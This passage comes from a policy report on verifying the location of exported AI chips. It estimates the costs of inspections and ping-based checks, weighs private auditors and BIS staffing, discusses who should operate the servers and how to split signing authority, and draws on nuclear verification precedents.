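Location checks will leave some sites unexplained, particularly near borders. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted valued the checks mainly for deciding which chips to investigate. In the example fleet, the landmark operator's two analysts could examine 880 alarms a year. If they failed to explain one in ten, inspectors would have 88 sites to visit a year.

Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that false positives would waste investigators' time, and that BIS would do better to spend more on end-use monitoring and on tracing sales through paperwork. How serious this problem is depends on how many alarms reach BIS. The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) counted about 150 criminal investigators. BIS field agents averaged at least 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security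 agents doing similar work. Another 88 cases would add less than one per investigator. But if 1% of daily site checks raised an alarm and the operator passed them all to BIS, each investigator would get 24 more cases a year, doubling the caseload.

Some owners keep their machines off outside networks for security, and a smuggler could claim to be doing the same. If 50 of the example fleet's sites were offline and inspectors visited each one every three months, they would make 200 visits a year. Offline licensing would not remove the need for these visits, because a license specifies the chip but not its location. An owner could carry new licenses to a chip that had moved.

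Auditing the operators takes different skills. At the certificate authority, an auditor would attend a key ceremony, check who had entered the secure room, and compare the number of certificates with the number of chips the factory had made. At a landmark server, the auditor would confirm the address and look for tampering. Each year, audits would take 15 person-days for each of two key sites, 20 for each of four factories, and 2 for each of 30 landmark servers. Checking license and register records would take another 50, for a total of 220 person-days. That is one full-time job, though several part-time specialists would probably share it.

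### An inspection, step by step

Suppose two inspectors visit chip 4471's data center in Malaysia, which should hold 1,000 chips.

1. They collect the site's register entries, export licenses, repair records and recent location results.
2. They get visas and the Malaysian government's permission, and give the data center as little notice as the rules allow.
3. On arrival, one inspector watches the loading dock while the other photographs the racks, so that nobody can bring chips in or take them out.
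4. They count the servers and compare the total with the register.
5. They draw a random sample of chips on the spot, open those servers, and check the serial numbers, the seals and any signs of tampering.
6. They disconnect each of those servers from the network and repeat the chips' identity check, so that the signed replies have to come from inside the server.
7. They read the electricity meter. A thousand busy H100s need more than a megawatt, so a much lower reading could mean that some of the chips are broken or fake.
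8. They look for missing chips in the repair records and ask the repairer to confirm that it has them.
9. They write up the results and list anything that needs another visit.

Inspectors can find an empty rack by counting servers, but they have to test a sample of chips to find a broken one with a working chip's label. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing or fake, a sample of *n* chips misses all of them with a probability of about (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspectors need to sample 59 chips if 5% are bad and about 300 if 1% are. These numbers hardly change with the size of the site, even for a data center with 50,000 chips. The owner has to stop work on the sampled servers, which is a good reason not to test every chip.

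A visit like this might take each inspector five days: one to prepare, one to travel, two at the site and one to write the report. For two inspectors, that is ten person-days per site.

### Permission from the host country

Officials of one country can't carry out inspections in another without its consent. BIS can make access a condition of an export license, so that the Malaysian cloud company agrees to let inspectors in. But Malaysia could still refuse the inspectors visas, insist on advance notice or send its own officials with them. Under a 2004 understanding, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges BIS's visits there and sends officials to attend them. GAO reported in a 2025 review of firearms exports that the rules for such visits vary by country and can be complex.

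Advance notice defeats much of the purpose of an inspection, as the Malaysian smuggling case shows. Rehman objects that the March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act requires only "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair, but stricter wording wouldn't be enough, because Congress can't order a foreign government to admit inspectors.

Rehman's model is nuclear inspection, to which governments have consented by treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, its inspectors can demand access to a location with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site, and governments must issue them visas valid for repeated visits over at least a year. The IAEA approved the model text in 1997, and ten years later fewer than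 100 countries had such a protocol in force. A chip agreement could spread faster, because the United States can refuse to sell chips to a country that won't sign, but a few of the example fleet's 40 countries would probably still not sign.

BIS can already put pressure on governments that block its visits. Under a policy from October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can place the company on its Unverified List, which restricts the company's purchases. After 60 more days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List, which usually cuts it off from controlled American goods. Four months is plenty of time to move chips out of a building, so a limit of one or two weeks, written into new export licenses, would suit AI chips better.

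### The officers BIS has now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and that the right people are using it. In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 54 before an export and 1,786 afterwards. Export control officers, who work from U.S. embassies and consulates, did about 88% of all the checks.

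BIS had 12 of these officers in mid-2025, so each did about 135 checks a year, or one every 1.6 working days. The officers also have other duties, so a typical check must take less time than that. The checks cover goods ranging from semiconductors to firearms and are much less thorough than the ten-day inspection described above.

The number of officers is growing quickly. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that BIS wanted to increase its overseas enforcement officials from 25 to 65, though the 25 may include posts that were still vacant. In late May, the International Trade Administration's *Regional Criminal Investigator (Export Control) Officer Job* (2026) advertised for officers in Paris, Panama City, Riyadh, Johannesburg and Seoul, none of which had an officer a year earlier.

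In countries where BIS has no officer, it sends teams of agents from the United States for about two weeks at a time. According to GAO, the teams schedule their checks weeks ahead and generally travel only between May and September, once Congress has provided the money. A smuggler there could reasonably expect no visit from October to April. BIS sometimes asks diplomats to do the checks instead, but they generally have no experience as investigators.

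Chip inspectors would also need better training. The four officers GAO interviewed had never overlapped with their predecessors, and BIS's written instructions dated from 2016. Poor checks can also harm honest companies. The House of Representatives' *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), a bill to expand the program, warns that failed or inconclusive checks can lead BIS to put companies on watch lists by mistake.

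That bill would have given BIS 90 days to set up a program with at least 20 officers abroad. Recruiting an outsider takes far longer. The 2026 vacancy notice requires a Top Secret clearance, a medical clearance that also covers accompanying family members, and a criminal investigator course or its equivalent. Federal hiring takes about 100 days on average. In 2024 and 2025, the government needed around eight months to complete the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases. The course lasts about 12 weeks. If embassy approval, housing and the move take another three months, an outsider could start work abroad after 12 to 18 months, depending on how many of these steps overlap.

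An agent who already has the clearance and training might be ready in four to eight months. This faster route is likely because BIS opened the 2026 vacancy only to current federal employees. If BIS chooses one of its own agents, however, it has to fill that agent's old job in the United States. The first tour lasts two years, so a staff of 65 could need about 32 replacements a year unless officers extended their stays. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last planned staffing across the whole bureau in 2016.

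Posting people abroad is also expensive. For fiscal 2026, BIS requested $19.5 million for overseas enforcement and hoped to have 30 officers. That is about $650,000 per officer, nearly three times the $240,000 that the Congressional Budget Office assumes for an average BIS employee.

### Staffing the example fleet

One visit a year to each of the 1,000 sites takes 10,000 person-days. An inspector works 220 days a year, so the example fleet needs about 45 inspectors, not counting managers or follow-up visits. Visiting only a random sample of sites would reduce the number of inspectors proportionally.

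| Sites visited per year | Visits | Inspectors | Salaries at $240,000 | Chance of visiting at least one of ten guilty sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2 | $0.5 million | 40% |
| 10% | 100 | 5 | $1.1 million | 65% |
| 25% | 250 | 11 | $2.7 million | 94% |
| 50% | 500 | 23 | $5.5 million | More than 99% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 45 | $10.9 million | 100% |
| Every site four times | 4,000 | 182 | $43.6 million | 100% |

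A 10% sample would probably include one of the ten guilty sites but miss about nine, so it is better for measuring smuggling than for stopping it. It may not deter much either. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Suppose a smuggler diverts 500 chips worth $15 million for a profit of $7.5 million. The fine could reach $30 million, so the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of getting caught is above 25%. Prison and the loss of future supplies are further deterrents, but a shell company may disappear without paying anything.

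Officials can do much better than random sampling if they have good leads. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that the State Department, which runs a similar program for weapons exports, found unfavorable results in less than one-third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025. An unfavorable result doesn't necessarily mean smuggling, and officials choose many of these cases because they look risky. But if 1% of sites had diverted chips, targeted visits that found diversion even one time in ten would succeed ten times as often as random visits.

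A risk-based program could include the 88 follow-up visits, 200 visits to offline sites and visits to a random 10% of the other 950 sites, for a total of 383 visits. Without the random visits, smugglers would learn what makes a site look safe. The table compares this program with one that also visits every site at least once a year. Its estimates include one additional auditor for the operators, a third more staff for management and scheduling, and $5,000 in travel costs per visit.

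| | Visits chosen mainly by risk | Every site at least once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 383 | 1,238 |
| Inspectors and auditors | 18 | 57 |
| All staff | 25 | 76 |
| Lead time | 12–18 months | 18–30 months |
| Set-up cost | $4 million | $10 million |
| Running cost per year | $8 million | $24 million |
| Running cost per chip per year | $8 | $24 |

The set-up figures cover six months of salaries before the inspectors start work, plus $1 million for equipment and software. If each inspector cost as much as a BIS officer abroad, the running costs would be much higher, at about $13 million for the smaller program and $42 million for the larger one, even without a separate travel budget. The lead times assume that the host countries have already agreed to the visits.

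The estimate of 45 inspectors also requires each inspector to make 44 visits a year, nearly one a week, because two people go on each visit. Few people would keep that up for long. If every visit needed its own trip and inspectors made only 22 trips a year, the program would need 91 inspectors. Grouping sites would reduce the number of trips, since the average country has 25 sites and a two-week trip could cover several.

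The IAEA's record suggests that this concern is justified. In the early 2020s, its roughly 275 inspectors spent about 14,000 days a year at some 1,300 facilities and other locations. That is about 11 days per location, close to the ten person-days assumed here, but only about 51 field days per inspector. Inspectors also need time to prepare, analyze results and write reports. The IAEA's safeguards budget was around €150 million a year, or about €115,000 per location, including laboratories, cameras and seals. Chips need much less equipment because they can authenticate themselves, so the IAEA's cost per location is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

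### Do pings find more smuggling per dollar?

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare inspections with ping-based location verification, estimating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. In Tavenner's interview, one of the researchers said that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings did in any scenario. CSET also concluded that pings scale better as the number of chips grows.

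A simple model shows why pings usually win and what could reverse the result. Suppose pings cost *F* a year and catch a share *q* of the diverted chips. Inspecting all *N* sites costs *c* per site and catches a share *r*. Inspections find more per dollar only if

*N* < (*F* × *r*) / (*c* × *q*)

Visiting only a random sample of sites doesn't change this limit, because the cost and the number of chips found fall together. An inspection in the example fleet costs about $16,000, including travel. Pings cost about $4 million a year for the landmark servers alone, or about $9 million with an independent certificate authority.

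| Yearly cost of pings | Cost per inspection | Share of diverted chips caught by pings | Share caught by inspections | Inspections win below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $16,000 | 90% | 90% | 250 sites |
| $9 million | $16,000 | 90% | 90% | 560 sites |
| $9 million | $34,500 (at BIS's overseas staff cost) | 90% | 90% | 260 sites |
| $9 million | $16,000 | 45% | 90% | 1,130 sites |
| $9 million | $5,000 (a short visit by a local officer) | 90% | 90% | 1,800 sites |

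With 1,000 sites, pings do better than inspections in the first three rows and worse in the last two. The result therefore depends on the cost of a visit and on how often smugglers can fool the pings. The last row overstates how well inspections do, because a short visit would probably miss more than a long one.

CSET's result is probably right for large fleets, since a ping network costs little more when companies add sites. But the number of scenarios adds little support, because they all come from the same model. The word "any" holds only for the range of costs and detection rates the researchers tried. Inspections would look better if chips were concentrated in a few hundred data centers or if many smugglers had learned to extract keys.

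The number of chips found per dollar also leaves out how quickly a diversion is detected and what evidence is collected. Daily pings could reveal a diversion within days, whereas a yearly visit would reveal it after six months on average. However, only inspectors can collect physical evidence. Both differences support CSET's advice to start with pings and follow up with visits.

### Video checks

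In the 2026 IAPS report, Avellar also considers on-site inspections too costly for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Remote video would be a cheaper step between pings and a visit. On a live call, an auditor would direct an employee through the data center and tell them where to point the camera. If each call took one person-day, including writing the report, five auditors could check all 1,000 sites once a year for about $1.1 million in salaries.

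CSET disagrees about video, which it found insufficiently secure. Among location methods, it judged only pings and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Avellar accepts that an owner could stage a video inspection or use AI to generate a false video feed.

An auditor can make a video call harder to fake by asking for things the owner can't prepare. For example, the auditor could pick a server during the call, ask the employee to unplug it, and see whether its eight chips stop answering pings. An accomplice at another site could unplug a smuggled server at the same moment, but would have to get this right every time. A suspicious video is therefore good reason to send an inspector, but a convincing one isn't enough to clear a site that has failed its location checks.

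### Private auditors and how long accreditation takes

Avellar argues that BIS is too small and its technology too old to do all this work, even with the larger budget the administration has requested. Exporters could do some of the checks themselves, or BIS could accredit independent auditors. A separate IAPS report, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, describes the auditor option in detail. No accreditation system exists yet.

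Private auditors could work in places where American officials can't easily go. A local inspection company has staff in the country and can enter a data center under an ordinary contract, without an embassy's help. But some governments would still object. In March 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for its clients, and detained five local employees. Auditors checking chips for the U.S. government could also face raids and detention.

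The best-documented timeline for building a workforce of auditors comes from the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors check whether U.S. defense contractors protect sensitive information.

| Date | Step | Time since the first standard |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | The Defense Department publishes the first standard, and a nonprofit accreditation body starts work | – |
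| Mid-2021 | The first assessment company receives authorization | About 1.5 years |
| November 2021 | The department announces a simpler version of the standard | 1.8 years |
| December 2024 | The final program rule takes effect | 4.9 years |
| January 2025 | Official certification assessments begin | 5 years |
| November 2025 | The department begins adding the requirement to contracts, mostly with self-assessments | 5.8 years |
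| November 2026 | Start date in the rule for wider use of outside assessments | 6.8 years |

Most of the delay came from changing the standard and writing the rules. The accreditation body authorized its first assessment company in about a year and a half, but official assessments did not begin until more than three years after that. By late 2025 there were roughly 80 such companies, while the department expected about 77,000 contractors to need an outside assessment eventually.

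A chip program would be much smaller than CMMC, and its inspectors would check a few physical facts instead of 110 security requirements. BIS could also start with large inspection companies that already have international accreditation and offices in most of the 40 countries. If BIS settled its standard early and did not change it, the first accredited auditors might start within 18 months, and there might be enough of them for the example fleet within two to three years. If BIS rewrote the standard halfway through, the process could take as long as CMMC did. BIS could save time by provisionally approving experienced companies while it wrote the full rules, with its own officers repeating some of their visits.

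### Who pays the auditor

A private auditor has a reason to overlook problems if the data center chooses and pays it. Reporting missing chips may lose the auditor a customer, and data centers will prefer auditors who never find anything. Bribery is another danger, because 500 diverted chips at $30,000 each are worth $15 million, more than 900 times the cost of the inspection that should expose the diversion.

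Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories had hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Their experiment, published in 2013, covered 473 factories. In one group, they assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Chip auditors would have much the same incentives, although owners can move chips before a visit, which they can't do with smoke.

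BIS could adopt the same measures. Exporters would pay a fixed fee per chip into a fund, and BIS would randomly assign two inspectors from different companies to each site shortly before the visit. Repeating 10% of the example fleet's 1,000 yearly visits would cost about $1.6 million. Auditors should also lose their accreditation for a false report and should not be allowed to sell advice to the companies they inspect. CMMC bars assessors from assessing companies they helped prepare in the previous three years.

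Government inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. When BIS had no officer available, it sometimes asked trade officials from another part of the Commerce Department to check firearms buyers. GAO found 14 such checks in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. In 11 of them, the official's other duties included recruiting foreign businesses to attend an American firearms trade show. In two cases, the official registered the buyer for the show while completing the check.

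The problem could also affect BIS's own officers, who work within the trade agency's offices abroad. One told GAO of feeling pressured by trade officials to join an event that might look like a conflict of interest. Under the 2026 vacancy notice, each officer still reports to the embassy's senior commercial officer as well as to BIS, and the duties include supporting trade fairs and trade missions when these relate to export controls. For chip inspections, BIS should remove those duties and have its officers report only to its enforcement staff. Otherwise, the official who counts a customer's chips could also be responsible for helping American companies sell more to that customer.

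## Who would run these services

The organizations that hold the keys, time the pings and keep the register could have conflicts of interest, as auditors could. The main candidates for this work are chip designers, BIS or another government agency, private companies certified by BIS, and an international body.

The table compares possible operators of a 120-server landmark network for the example fleet. The cost for BIS is the earlier estimate, which could fall by about $1.2 million if the network used staff who are already on duty around the clock. The third-party figure adds an assumed 10% fee, three BIS employees to supervise the contract and $200,000 for audits. The international figure adds an assumed secretariat of 20 people.

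| | Chip designer | BIS | Certified third party | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start | Already running for newer NVIDIA chips; 1–2 years for designers with no attestation service | 12–18 months after funding | 19–32 months | Probably several years |
| Cost per year | $2.4–3.0 million for each designer | $3.6–4.2 million | $4.9–5.5 million | $8.4–9.0 million |
| Keys and customer data | Has both | Has export license records, but needs the designers' certificates | Can work with public keys and network addresses | Sees what its members allow |
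| Conflict of interest | Sells the chips | Faces political pressure over trade | Depends on whoever pays it | Members may protect their own companies |
| Liability for mistakes | Sales contracts usually limit it | Foreign owners can rarely sue | Contract and insurance | Usually immune in national courts |
| Acceptability to foreign buyers | Medium | Low | Depends on its owners and home country | High |

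### Designers and government agencies

A chip designer can start soonest because it already has the keys, the firmware and the customers. It can also make those customers cooperate. NVIDIA now requires neoclouds to list their customers and each one's capacity needs before it allocates any GPUs, according to Faisal, and it can take chips back if a data center runs late. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a report that cloud providers in the region must join NVIDIA's monitoring program to become official partners. BIS would need a rule or a license condition to require the same. But NVIDIA has this power only while its chips are scarce, and a small designer may never have it.

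According to the Center for AI Safety, one advantage of the Chip Security Act is that companies, not the government, would prove where chips are. That should reassure buyers who dislike government monitoring, but it leaves the seller to report on its own sales. On December 3, senators pressed NVIDIA's chief executive about how many of its chips may have reached China, and how. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) examines the unanswered questions.

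Export law adds to the conflict of interest. A company generally may not sell or service goods that it knows are part of a violation, so after a failed location check the designer can lose a customer and prosecutors can gain evidence against the designer. This gives the designer a reason to set a high threshold for alarms. Congress could weaken that incentive by protecting companies that report failures promptly. The designer also has some reason to catch smuggling, because a scandal could lead Congress to ban sales that are now legal.

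Customer data is another problem. NVIDIA decides which cloud companies get scarce chips, and a full register would tell it even more about those companies' businesses. AMD would be very unlikely to give NVIDIA its customer list, so each chip designer would probably run a separate system.

BIS does not sell chips, and it can act on what it finds. Tavenner's interview lists the evidence that BIS already uses, including trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' own disclosures. BIS can compare a suspicious ping with this evidence, while a private operator might see only the ping. BIS could also run the network without first selecting and certifying a contractor.

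Its weaknesses are staff, money and independence. The regular budget may provide nothing for the network before October 2027, and a change of policy could halt the work, as happened with licensing in 2025. Foreign chip owners would have little recourse if it made a mistake, because U.S. law generally bars negligence claims against the government that arise abroad or challenge policy decisions. These owners may also refuse to deal with an American enforcement agency. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking.

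Another agency could do the technical work. The National Security Agency already runs the root of a large certificate system and has the necessary skills, but foreign buyers would trust it even less than they trust BIS.

### The third party that CSET recommends

CSET recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Reporting misplaced chips is a separate job, so a chip designer could do it while an outsider ran the measuring equipment.

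The reason is sound, but certification alone doesn't remove the conflict. BIS could certify several operators and let chip companies hire any of them. That would need little public money, but companies would favor the operator that raised the fewest alarms. If BIS hired one operator, the operator would have less reason to please chip companies, but BIS would need funding and would have to run a competition for the contract. A compromise would be to collect a fixed fee per chip and have BIS choose the operator. The operator's pay shouldn't depend on the number of alarms it raises, or it might profit from the false positives that Hoefer expects legitimate companies to spend time reporting.

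If BIS chooses the operator, there are four additional steps. The times are rough estimates.

1. Standards, three to six months. BIS specifies how accurately the operator must know each server's position, how it must protect keys and customer data, how quickly it must report failures, and who may own it.
2. Selection, three to six months. BIS invites bids, tests the bidders' methods and investigates their owners. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, which has 100 days to rule.
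3. Contract, one to two months. The two sides settle the price, the liability for errors, the ownership of the data and the handover to a future operator.
4. Certification, two to three months. Outside testers attack the software, visit some of the servers and check the results against chips at known places.

Certification can happen during the three-month trial that the network needs anyway. The other steps add 7 to 14 months to the 12 to 18 needed to build the network, for a total of 19 to 32 months. A protest could add three more months. A company that already has suitable software and servers could save several months of building, but BIS would still have to write the standards and choose the company.

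An independent operator is therefore unlikely to be ready by the end of 2027, when the first requirement of the Chip Security Act could take effect. CSET's proposed testing period would help, because NVIDIA and others could use their own tools while BIS selected an operator. BIS should require every tool to use a published format for signed replies from the start, or the chips might need new firmware when the operator changed.

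A neutral operator can lose its independence and take years to replace, as the American telephone system shows. Since the late 1990s, private companies have run the database that lets customers keep their numbers when they switch providers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires the operator to be independent of the phone companies. Lockheed Martin ran the database first, but had to sell the business in 1999 because it was buying a satellite communications company. The new owner, Neustar, ran the database for almost two decades. Replacing Neustar took more than five years, from the invitation to bid in February 2013 to the end of the transition in May 2018, and Neustar challenged the FCC's choice in court.

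A chip network would have far fewer records to move and, at first, no existing operator that could sue, so the first selection should be much quicker. But its operator could also be sold to a chip company or a foreign investor. The contract should let BIS end the arrangement after a change of ownership, and a second company should have copies of the software and server records.

### The companies that want the work

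GeoComply is the most visible candidate. It checks customers' locations for companies such as Amazon Prime Video, FanDuel and the BBC, and says its technology is on more than 200 million devices. In February 2026, GeoComply and the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that promotes American technology, published a paper urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. The paper proposes servers run by "trusted entities" in friendly countries but doesn't specify who those entities should be.

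The best argument for private operators is that the government already relies on private location services to enforce sanctions. The Treasury Department recommends that online financial companies use location data to avoid serving people in sanctioned places. The financial company remains responsible for any violation, and the vendor only supplies the tool. Chip companies could use the same arrangement. But a smuggler with 10,000 chips usually has more money and expertise than a person trying to open a forbidden account, and so may be better able to evade location checks.

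In June, GeoComply signed an industry letter supporting the bill, along with Multibeam, which makes chipmaking equipment, and Fortaegis, a hardware security company. NBC News noted that all three would likely benefit from new security requirements, which is a reason to test their claims. The GeoComply paper calls the private key in an advanced chip "unextractable", while O'Gara and colleagues treat extraction of that key as an attack to plan for. BIS should therefore give bidders some chips with copied keys and see whether they notice the copying.

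Liability could deter good bidders. The contractor in the table would earn $4.0 million to $4.6 million a year, excluding the cost of BIS supervision and audits. If chips stopped working after failed checks, a mistake that shut down a site of 50,000 chips for 62 days would cost the owner $149 million, more than 30 times the contractor's yearly revenue. Few insurers would cover that risk cheaply for an untested service. The government could agree to pay claims above a limit, or ensure that the operator's mistakes can't stop chips.

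### The case for an international body

Foreign buyers have the most reason to accept an operator that no single government controls. An international body could keep operating through a US government shutdown or a change of administration, and other governments might admit its inspectors more readily than BIS agents. It could also check chips from Chinese designers, which an American agency has no practical way to do.

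But for American export controls, these advantages probably don't justify the delay, since governments would have to agree on membership, funding, voting and access to data. If countries that smugglers route chips through became members, their officials might learn which shipments were under suspicion. Governments with large roles in chipmaking, such as those of the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could start with a simpler arrangement. It would be less neutral, but one government could no longer change the rules alone.

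### Separating the power to find chips from the power to stop them

The most dangerous arrangement would be to give any one body both a list of every owner's chips and the means to disable them, because it could then single out a company or a country. Al Ramiah and colleagues separate setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, much as a tax system has a tax code, collection and audits. Chip licensing also needs a division within enforcement, between the officials who know who owns the chips and the people who sign the licenses.

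| Body | What it knows | What it can do alone | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark operator | Public keys, network addresses and approximate locations | Report a failed check | Look up the owner or stop the chip |
| Register keeper | Owners and street addresses | Match a failed check to a site | Ping the chip or stop it |
| BIS case officers | The full file on a site under review | Recommend a refusal | Sign or block a license |
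| Three license signers, any two of which can act | Chip numbers and BIS's decisions | Ask for a review | Approve or stop a chip |

If chip 4471 fails its checks, the landmark operator sends the chip's public key to the register keeper, who finds the owner and opens a case at BIS. An officer investigates and recommends refusing the next license. The signers see the chip number and confirm that the officer followed the required procedure. The chip stops working only if at least two of the three signers withhold their signatures.

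The number of required signatures matters because an issuer can halt a chip by doing nothing. A sole signer could stop the whole fleet, and so could any one of three signers if all three had to sign. If any two of the three were enough, it would take two signers to either forge or block a license. Under the two-thirds rule Petrie suggests, it would take six members of a group of nine to forge a license but only four to block one.

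The separation is imperfect. Network addresses often reveal which company runs a data center, so the landmark operator could guess who many of the owners are. The designer is a bigger exception because it knows its customers and signs the firmware, so it could release an update that halted their chips. New chips could require a second signature from an independent reviewer on any firmware. Owners of existing chips would have to rely on published code and their ability to refuse an update.

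Splitting signing authority among American bodies would protect against a thief or a corrupt official, but Congress or a determined president might be able to direct all of them. Foreign buyers would be better protected if two of the three signers were outside the United States, because the US could then stop a lawful chip only by persuading one of those two.

The six bodies in the table need at least five data links: from the landmark operator to the register keeper, from the register keeper to BIS, and from BIS to each signer. Each link needs a common format, a security test and a written agreement about who may see which data. The bodies could do much of this while they hired staff, but a joint rehearsal would have to wait until all six were ready. Three to six extra months seems a reasonable allowance for this work.

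The split also slows each refusal, because a case passes between bodies three times. If each handover took a week and detection took 30 days, a diverted chip on 90-day licenses could run for up to 141 days instead of 120. On Petrie's 7.7-day licenses, the maximum would rise from 38 days to 59. A deadline of one working day per handover would remove most of that delay, but each body might then need its own round-the-clock desk, at about $1.2 million a year. Location checks without licensing need no signers and could use a simpler split.

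### When neither side trusts the other's keys

The United States can require its own exporters to use an American certificate authority. But it couldn't expect China to accept that authority under an agreement to limit AI development, nor would it accept a Chinese one. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' advisers, describes trusted verification as one of the most important ways to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Two rival states would need keys, servers and inspections that both of them trust.

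To set up joint signing, each state would generate its own private key while the other's experts watched, without revealing the key to them. The factory would build both public keys into every chip, and each state would cut open a random sample of finished chips to check for hidden circuits or extra keys. Joint signing would be harder for licenses than for certificates. A chip's identity certificate would be valid only if both states had signed it, so neither could certify a nonexistent chip alone.

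| Signatures the chip needs | Who can keep a chip running | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Either state's | Either state alone | Both, by refusing together |
| Both states' | Both together | Either state alone |
| Any two from the two states and a neutral body | Any two | Any two, by refusing |

The first rule is useless for enforcement because each state could always license its own chips. Under the second, either state could shut down the other's data centers during a crisis, so neither is likely to agree to it. The third avoids both problems but depends on a neutral body that both states trust, and that body would be a prime target for bribery and for theft of its key.

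Duplicate landmarks would let each state rely on its own measurements. Both would ping the same chip and publish their signed times. Their distance limits could differ without either being wrong. Suppose the two landmarks are 1,000 kilometers apart. If one puts the chip within 300 kilometers and the other within 900, the two circles overlap, and the chip can be in the overlap. If the second limit were 500 kilometers, the circles wouldn't meet, so either one of the measurements would be false or two machines would be using the same key. The general test for a contradiction is

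*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> < *d*

where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the distance limits and *d* is the distance between the landmarks. Any contradiction would lead to an inspection.

To locate chips in a large country, the other state would need some landmark servers inside that country. If the nearest foreign server were 1,500 kilometers from a chip, the Tokyo ratio of 2.3 would give an upper limit of about 3,450 kilometers on the chip's distance from the server, which would reveal little about its location. Each state could put sealed servers in the other's country, with its own seals and cameras. The host could cut the cable, but it couldn't forge a server's signature without breaking into the server. Duplicating the network would raise the international body's cost from $8.4–9.0 million a year to about $12–13 million.

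To catch what the servers missed, inspectors from each state would count the other's chips, take samples and check the seals. If the hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel tested prove reliable in large fleets, both sides could measure each chip's fingerprint when they first recorded the chip and use it to identify the chip later, without trusting a stored key.

Such inspections can begin quickly when both governments want them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987, and their inspectors started work on July 1, 1988, less than seven months later. American inspectors checked more than 100 Soviet sites in the first two months. But missiles are much easier to count than chips, and the two countries had negotiated for years before signing.

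### How ready the technology is

The location of a rival's chips doesn't show what they are computing, which an agreement on AI development would probably also have to cover. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a study led from Oxford, concludes that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources but would need five years of serious effort to verify rules on data center computations. It is less certain about a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies, which it rates a "maybe".

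One scheme in the Oxford study needs special verification hardware in each data center and a separate data center that both sides have inspected and trust. A state could rerun part of a declared computation there and compare the results without revealing its secrets to the other side. The estimate is based on pessimistic assumptions, including that states can train large models across many small data centers and that an agreement would cover secret military uses. A less demanding agreement might be ready sooner.

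Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart reach a similar view in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in, but most of the paper's methods need years of research. Existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded state. The add-on security device the paper suggests would be ready sooner, in two to three years. The paper calls a data center trusted by both rivals "a tall order" and lists it among the projects that need to start early.

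Both studies rely on expert judgment because nobody has built a complete system of this kind. Their estimates cover research and engineering but not negotiation. Governments could do much of the research before reaching an agreement. Rehman similarly argues for keeping records of exported chips now, because those records could help verify a treaty later.

### The nuclear test ban's monitoring network

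The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for rival states building a shared monitoring network. It provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories across 89 countries. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the ocean and atmosphere, and radioactive particles and gases.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| September 1996 | The treaty opens for signature |
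| March 1997 | The organization's staff start work in Vienna |
| 2000 | The organization certifies its first stations |
| About 2010 | It has certified about 80% of the facilities |
| December 2016 | It certifies the first station in China |
| June 2017 | It certifies the last of 11 ocean sound stations |
| Mid-2020s | It has certified just over 90% of the facilities |

The organization took about 13 years to certify the first 80% of its facilities, and roughly another 13 to certify the next 10%. Its yearly budget is around $130 million, or nearly $390,000 per facility, but that budget also pays for the data center in Vienna and preparations for inspections.

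Geography caused some of the delay. Engineers had to build stations in Antarctica and on remote islands, and one off Chile took four years to replace after a tsunami destroyed it in 2010. Politics caused some of the longest delays. India never signed the treaty, and the location of one station is still listed as "to be determined". The treaty can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. In 2025 it still lacked ratifications from nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, so the organization couldn't carry out the inspections it allows.

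A host country can also interrupt the data. In August 2019, two Russian stations stopped transmitting two days after a deadly explosion at a missile test site, and two more followed. If rival states shared landmark servers, they should expect similar interruptions and decide in advance how long a server may go without transmitting before inspectors can visit.

The network was useful while much of it was still incomplete. In 2006, more than 20 of its seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test. A partial landmark network could likewise cover the largest data centers first.

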